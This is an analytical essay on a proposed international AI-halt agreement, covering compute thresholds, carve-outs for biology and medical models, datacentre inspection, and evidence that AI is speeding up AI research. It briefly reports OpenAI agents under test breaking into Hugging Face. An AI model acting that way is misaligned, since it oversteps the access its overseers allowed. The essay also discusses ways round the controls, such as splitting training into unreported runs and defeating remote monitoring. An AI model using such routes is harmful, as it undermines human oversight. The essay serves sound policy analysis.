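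The November agreement doesn't settle how the CTB should treat such a case. Evo 2 applies AI to biology, which Article VIII encourages, but the same article restricts methods that would dramatically reduce the computation needed to build general systems. It also prohibits publishing research that the CTB has banned. The team might not know whether the restriction covered its design until someone had tried it on language. Even if the CTB allowed the research, the team could not use the design in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the CTB had added it to the Whitelist. The agreement describes a single list for all subjects, so approving a method for DNA would apparently approve it for chatbots too.

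Scher and colleagues respond mainly with supervision. They want to keep the research restrictions as narrow as possible and place auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research. A large biology laboratory that designs its own networks would be an obvious candidate. Auditing could work for a few dozen laboratories, but it would make the promise to encourage their research less attractive.

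Biologists may not need many new methods, however. In *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the EDEN team compared three network designs on microbial DNA and found that the ordinary transformer learned the biology best as the models grew. The developers of AlphaFold 3 also replaced a specialised component with a fairly standard one. If old methods are good enough, the CTB could keep the Whitelist short with little loss to biology. But the EDEN comparison covers only microbial DNA, and the Evo 2 team found that its own design learned from DNA more efficiently than a transformer, so it remains uncertain how much a short list would hold biology back.

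### The weapons risk from biology models

Aguirre's worry that a narrow virology system could help a person make a dangerous virus extends to other biology models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* warns that AI may increasingly contribute to the most serious biological risks, partly because automated laboratories could supply data that today's models lack. In Epoch AI's survey of biology models, only 3.2% had any documented safeguards and 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release. Excluding the leading general language models, only 1.4% had safeguards.

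The Evo 2 team was an exception. It left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, and the finished model performed poorly on human viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* takes this as evidence that the choice of training data shapes what a biology model can do. Brixi and colleagues caution that further training might undo the protection.

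Epoch AI suggests that computation might matter even less for misuse than for useful biology. A small model trained on dangerous data could fall below the Monitored Threshold, where the drafts require no approval. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that an earlier American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological sequences, lower than the one for other models. MIRI's drafts have no separate threshold for biology, and their carve-out for medical technology could make the rules looser for biology than for other fields.

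Scher and colleagues include new biological weapons among the risks of AI. They think humanity would probably survive a catastrophe caused by such weapons, and they designed the agreement around ASI, which they think humanity would not survive. They also argue that a halt would reduce misuse by stopping general models from improving. This is plausible for chatbots that give advice on laboratory work, but a halt would do little about specialised models that need no more computation than a university can afford. The CTB could pause a monitored run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities", which might include weapons capabilities, but governments would need a separate law for the smaller models.

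### The carve-out and MIRI's medical note

The medical carve-out is much looser than the approach in MIRI's September 2025 note on medical AI, in which MIRI said it would train such a system only on bare facts. Article IV does not restrict the content of the training data, require a medical system to be narrow, or limit the size of an exempted run. MIRI's *Summary* describes the exemption as covering specialised runs for "narrow safety or medical purposes", but the article refers only to "medical technology". A company could ask to train a medical assistant on the whole internet with 10^26 FLOP, and the CTB could agree if the director-general considered it safe.

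The stopping rules differ as well. MIRI's note would end the project at the first warning sign. Under the November agreement, the CTB may pause a worrying run and let it resume once the CTB judges that doing so is safe. MIRI also expresses confidence in at most about ten people to run such a project, whereas the agreement leaves the judgement to an official appointed jointly by the United States and China.

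Systems like ESM3 need far fewer precautions than the ambitious medical AI in MIRI's note, but Article IV covers both in the same words. The CTB would see the code and data for every large run, so it could insist on the note's precautions where they were needed, although the agreement does not require it to.

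## Keeping existing AI services as models grew more capable in 2026

Carve-outs matter mainly for systems that nobody has built yet. The services people already use would continue because the November 2025 agreement limits training, and running a finished model involves no training. Scher and colleagues give "(extant versions of) ChatGPT" as a legitimate use of AI chips. OpenAI could keep offering the versions that existed when the agreement took effect, however much computation was used to train them, but it could not train a successor on the same scale.

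The permission depends on inspection. Any cluster above the 16-chip limit would be in a declared datacentre, where Article VII requires continuous checks. Inspectors might watch in person or by camera, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If the CTB decides such checks cannot rule out prohibited activity, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues think chip owners could probably get round today's remote monitoring, so at first ChatGPT could run only where inspectors were on site. They cite an estimate that secure monitoring inside the chips would take two to five years to develop.

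Inspectors would mainly need to tell inference from training. A large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must constantly share their corrections to the model's parameters. During inference, small groups of chips answer users' questions independently, and little more than text passes in and out of each group. The CTB could therefore require slow connections between groups, which would still let them serve users but would leave a large training run waiting for data most of the time. The CTB could also cap the chips' speed or numerical precision.

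Scher and colleagues say this difference holds for the algorithms of 2025. Training methods that tolerate slow connections would weaken it, which is one reason Article VIII restricts research on distributed training. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to spot, because much of the run is inference, with the model producing attempts at answers.

A company can shut down its own AI service but can't recall a model it has released for download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, many of them openly available. They do not think governments could stop people from using the open models. Large modifications are easier to prevent, because they need more chips than people can easily hide. The agreement therefore classes any training of an older model as post-training and prohibits it above 10^23 FLOP, the Strict Post-training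 Threshold. For gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 2% of the original computation.

### A hospital assistant under the post-training limit

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant to summarise patients' notes, and the assistant runs on an open general-purpose model that has 70 billion parameters and predates the agreement. The hospital could go on using it unchanged, without inspection if it stayed within the 16-chip limit. If it wanted to train the model further, the rule would depend on how much computation the training used. The table estimates how much text the hospital could train on with each amount of computation, at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word).

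| Further training (FLOP) | Text covered | Time on 16 H100s | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | About 2.4 billion tokens | About 18 hours | No report or approval |
| 5 × 10^22 | About 120 billion tokens | About 5 weeks | Report in advance; American and Chinese approval |
| 2 × 10^23 | About 480 billion tokens | About 21 weeks | Prohibited |

A hospital that only wanted the assistant to learn its guidelines and house style would probably need no more than the smallest run. For the middle-sized run, it would have to show CTB staff any patient records in the training data.

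It is unclear whether a medical carve-out could permit the largest run. By size, the run falls between the two main thresholds, where a carve-out can create a presumption of approval. But Article IV separately prohibits post-training on that scale, and its paragraph on carve-outs doesn't mention the post-training limit. Since the CTB can exempt much larger runs that train a model from scratch, it might reasonably assume that it could exempt this one. However, there is a case for a firmer rule on old models, because some are already more capable than anything a developer could train within the limits. The CTB could avoid the question by raising the post-training limit, if both governments agreed.

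The agreement also has no rule for adding successive runs together. The hospital could apparently train its assistant with 9 × 10^21 FLOP every month, tell nobody, and pass a total of 10^23 within a year. An inspector might argue that the series was a single run. The missing rule would hardly matter for a hospital, but a company could use the same method to keep improving a leading model.

### The judgement of August 2025

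The exemption depends on a judgement about how capable existing models are. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their use to bring superintelligence substantially closer. Inspectors could therefore look for new training and largely ignore how people used existing models. But if a model could cause catastrophic harm through inference, or could automate much of AI development, they wrote, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, and those controls would be more invasive. Monitoring would become harder the longer AI advanced before an agreement, and might become impossible.

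In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited a report that AI wrote as much as 30% of Microsoft's code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. In July 2026 OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in showed that models could do real harm just by being used.

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in early November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March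 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers publicly available models. It estimates their time horizons, meaning how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's original chart showed the best horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November report adds much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are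 still improving exponentially.

The models did worse where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models manage in practice, and 41 times as long for Google's.

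This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme by itself. But the August 2025 judgement was about whether using existing models brings ASI substantially closer, which they could do without that ability. People who still choose the direction of research can work much faster by handing thousands of short tasks to AI, so Naam's figures are compatible with METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled. If that estimate is even roughly right, the judgement no longer holds for the best models of late 2026.

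A halt would remove part of the danger. METR measured the acceleration at a company with enormous numbers of chips. Under the agreement, researchers could test their ideas only in small runs or in larger ones that inspectors had approved, even with AI's help. The main remaining risk would be that researchers find more efficient algorithms, which Scher and colleagues say could compensate for the limits on hardware. If AI doubled the pace of these improvements, the computation needed for a given ability would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold.

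Existing models already help with AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Researchers randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot tested only one task, but it shows that the pace of AI research during a halt could depend heavily on which models stayed in use.

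Controls on use would be far more intrusive than controls on training. An agent looking for a better training method uses chips much as an agent writing payroll software does, so inspectors would have to screen users' requests. Many AI companies already screen for requests about biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues are unsure how thorough this screening is. Nobody could screen requests to an open model running on a few private chips. MIRI's May 2026 summary seems to call for such screening in datacentres. It says that facilities must confirm that their chips perform no prohibited "training or research", whereas Article VII names only large-scale training as an example. The summary doesn't explain how inspectors would recognise prohibited research.

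### Getting more from an unchanged model

A model whose parameters never change can still produce better results, because these also depend on its instructions and the software around it. That software may let the model keep notes, run programs, check its work and try again. In August, Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported on one such system, Intology's Locus. It was tested on PostTrainBench, which measures how well an AI can improve an open model by training it further. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1% without special software and 44.7% with Locus, above Fable 5's 41.8%.

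On this test, better software raised the score more than switching to a stronger model did, but new models have contributed more over time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, so newer models account for a gain of about 24 percentage points and Locus for about 11. A halt would stop the larger source of improvement, while the smaller one might continue for decades.

The agreement is ambiguous about systems like Locus. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The activities listed in Article VIII concern training methods and chips. But the article's general test, whether research would "materially advance toward ASI", is broad enough to cover such systems, and the commentary says that the ban would need to include better inference algorithms. The CTB would have to decide whether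 the ban applies to them. A prohibition would be hard to enforce, since anyone with access to a model can experiment with prompts.

In their notes on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues say the CTB has reason to watch for prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better. But the article lets the CTB demand tests only of models that developers train or post-train under the agreement. On a plain reading, the CTB could not require a test of a 2026 model that has had no further training.

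An old model could also help to train new ones. With more computation, Locus produced small models that together outperformed the official, human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B. A model with 1.7 billion parameters could train on nearly a trillion tokens before its developer had to report the run. An agent could therefore run many such experiments on an unmonitored cluster, and only the research ban would prohibit them.

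### A date, a list or a test

The November agreement counts a model as old if it existed when the agreement took effect, and nobody knows when that would be. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path through several stages of disclosure and negotiation, and companies could keep training better models during most of it. Even short delays matter because models can improve quickly. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated time horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12 between two models released two and a half months apart. The second figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

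A date announced in advance would also encourage companies to finish their largest runs before then. And the agreement doesn't require an old model to have been in public use. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's observation that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. A company could apparently release one of these after the halt began.

MIRI's published positions have not settled which existing models should stay in use. Yudkowsky left the question open in his March 2023 article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues announced a plan that would preserve "current, beneficial AI applications". In their 2026 conference paper, they keep the same training thresholds and promise access to "current, safe AI applications". MIRI's May 2026 summary doesn't specify which models should stay in use either. By December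 2026, "current" covered much more capable models than it had a year earlier.

Governments could instead fix a date in the past. August 2025 would fit the team's own judgement, but people would lose services they rely on, and open models released since then would remain in circulation. Another option is a list of approved models, like the CTB's list of approved training methods. Inspectors could enforce it in datacentres by rerunning some declared jobs on an approved copy and comparing the answers. If the CTB's usual rules applied, though, the United States and China could each veto the other's models.

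A capability test would fit MIRI's reasoning best. Scher and colleagues chose to measure computation because a new system's abilities are hard to predict, but the CTB could examine a finished model directly. However, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as the full title of the November report by Kinniment and colleagues puts it. A result would also hold only for the software used in the test, as Opus 5's two scores on PostTrainBench show. The CTB would therefore have to test each model with the best software available, repeat the test as the software improved, and be able to withdraw approval. If an open model failed, inspectors could keep it out of the monitored datacentres, but not off smaller clusters.
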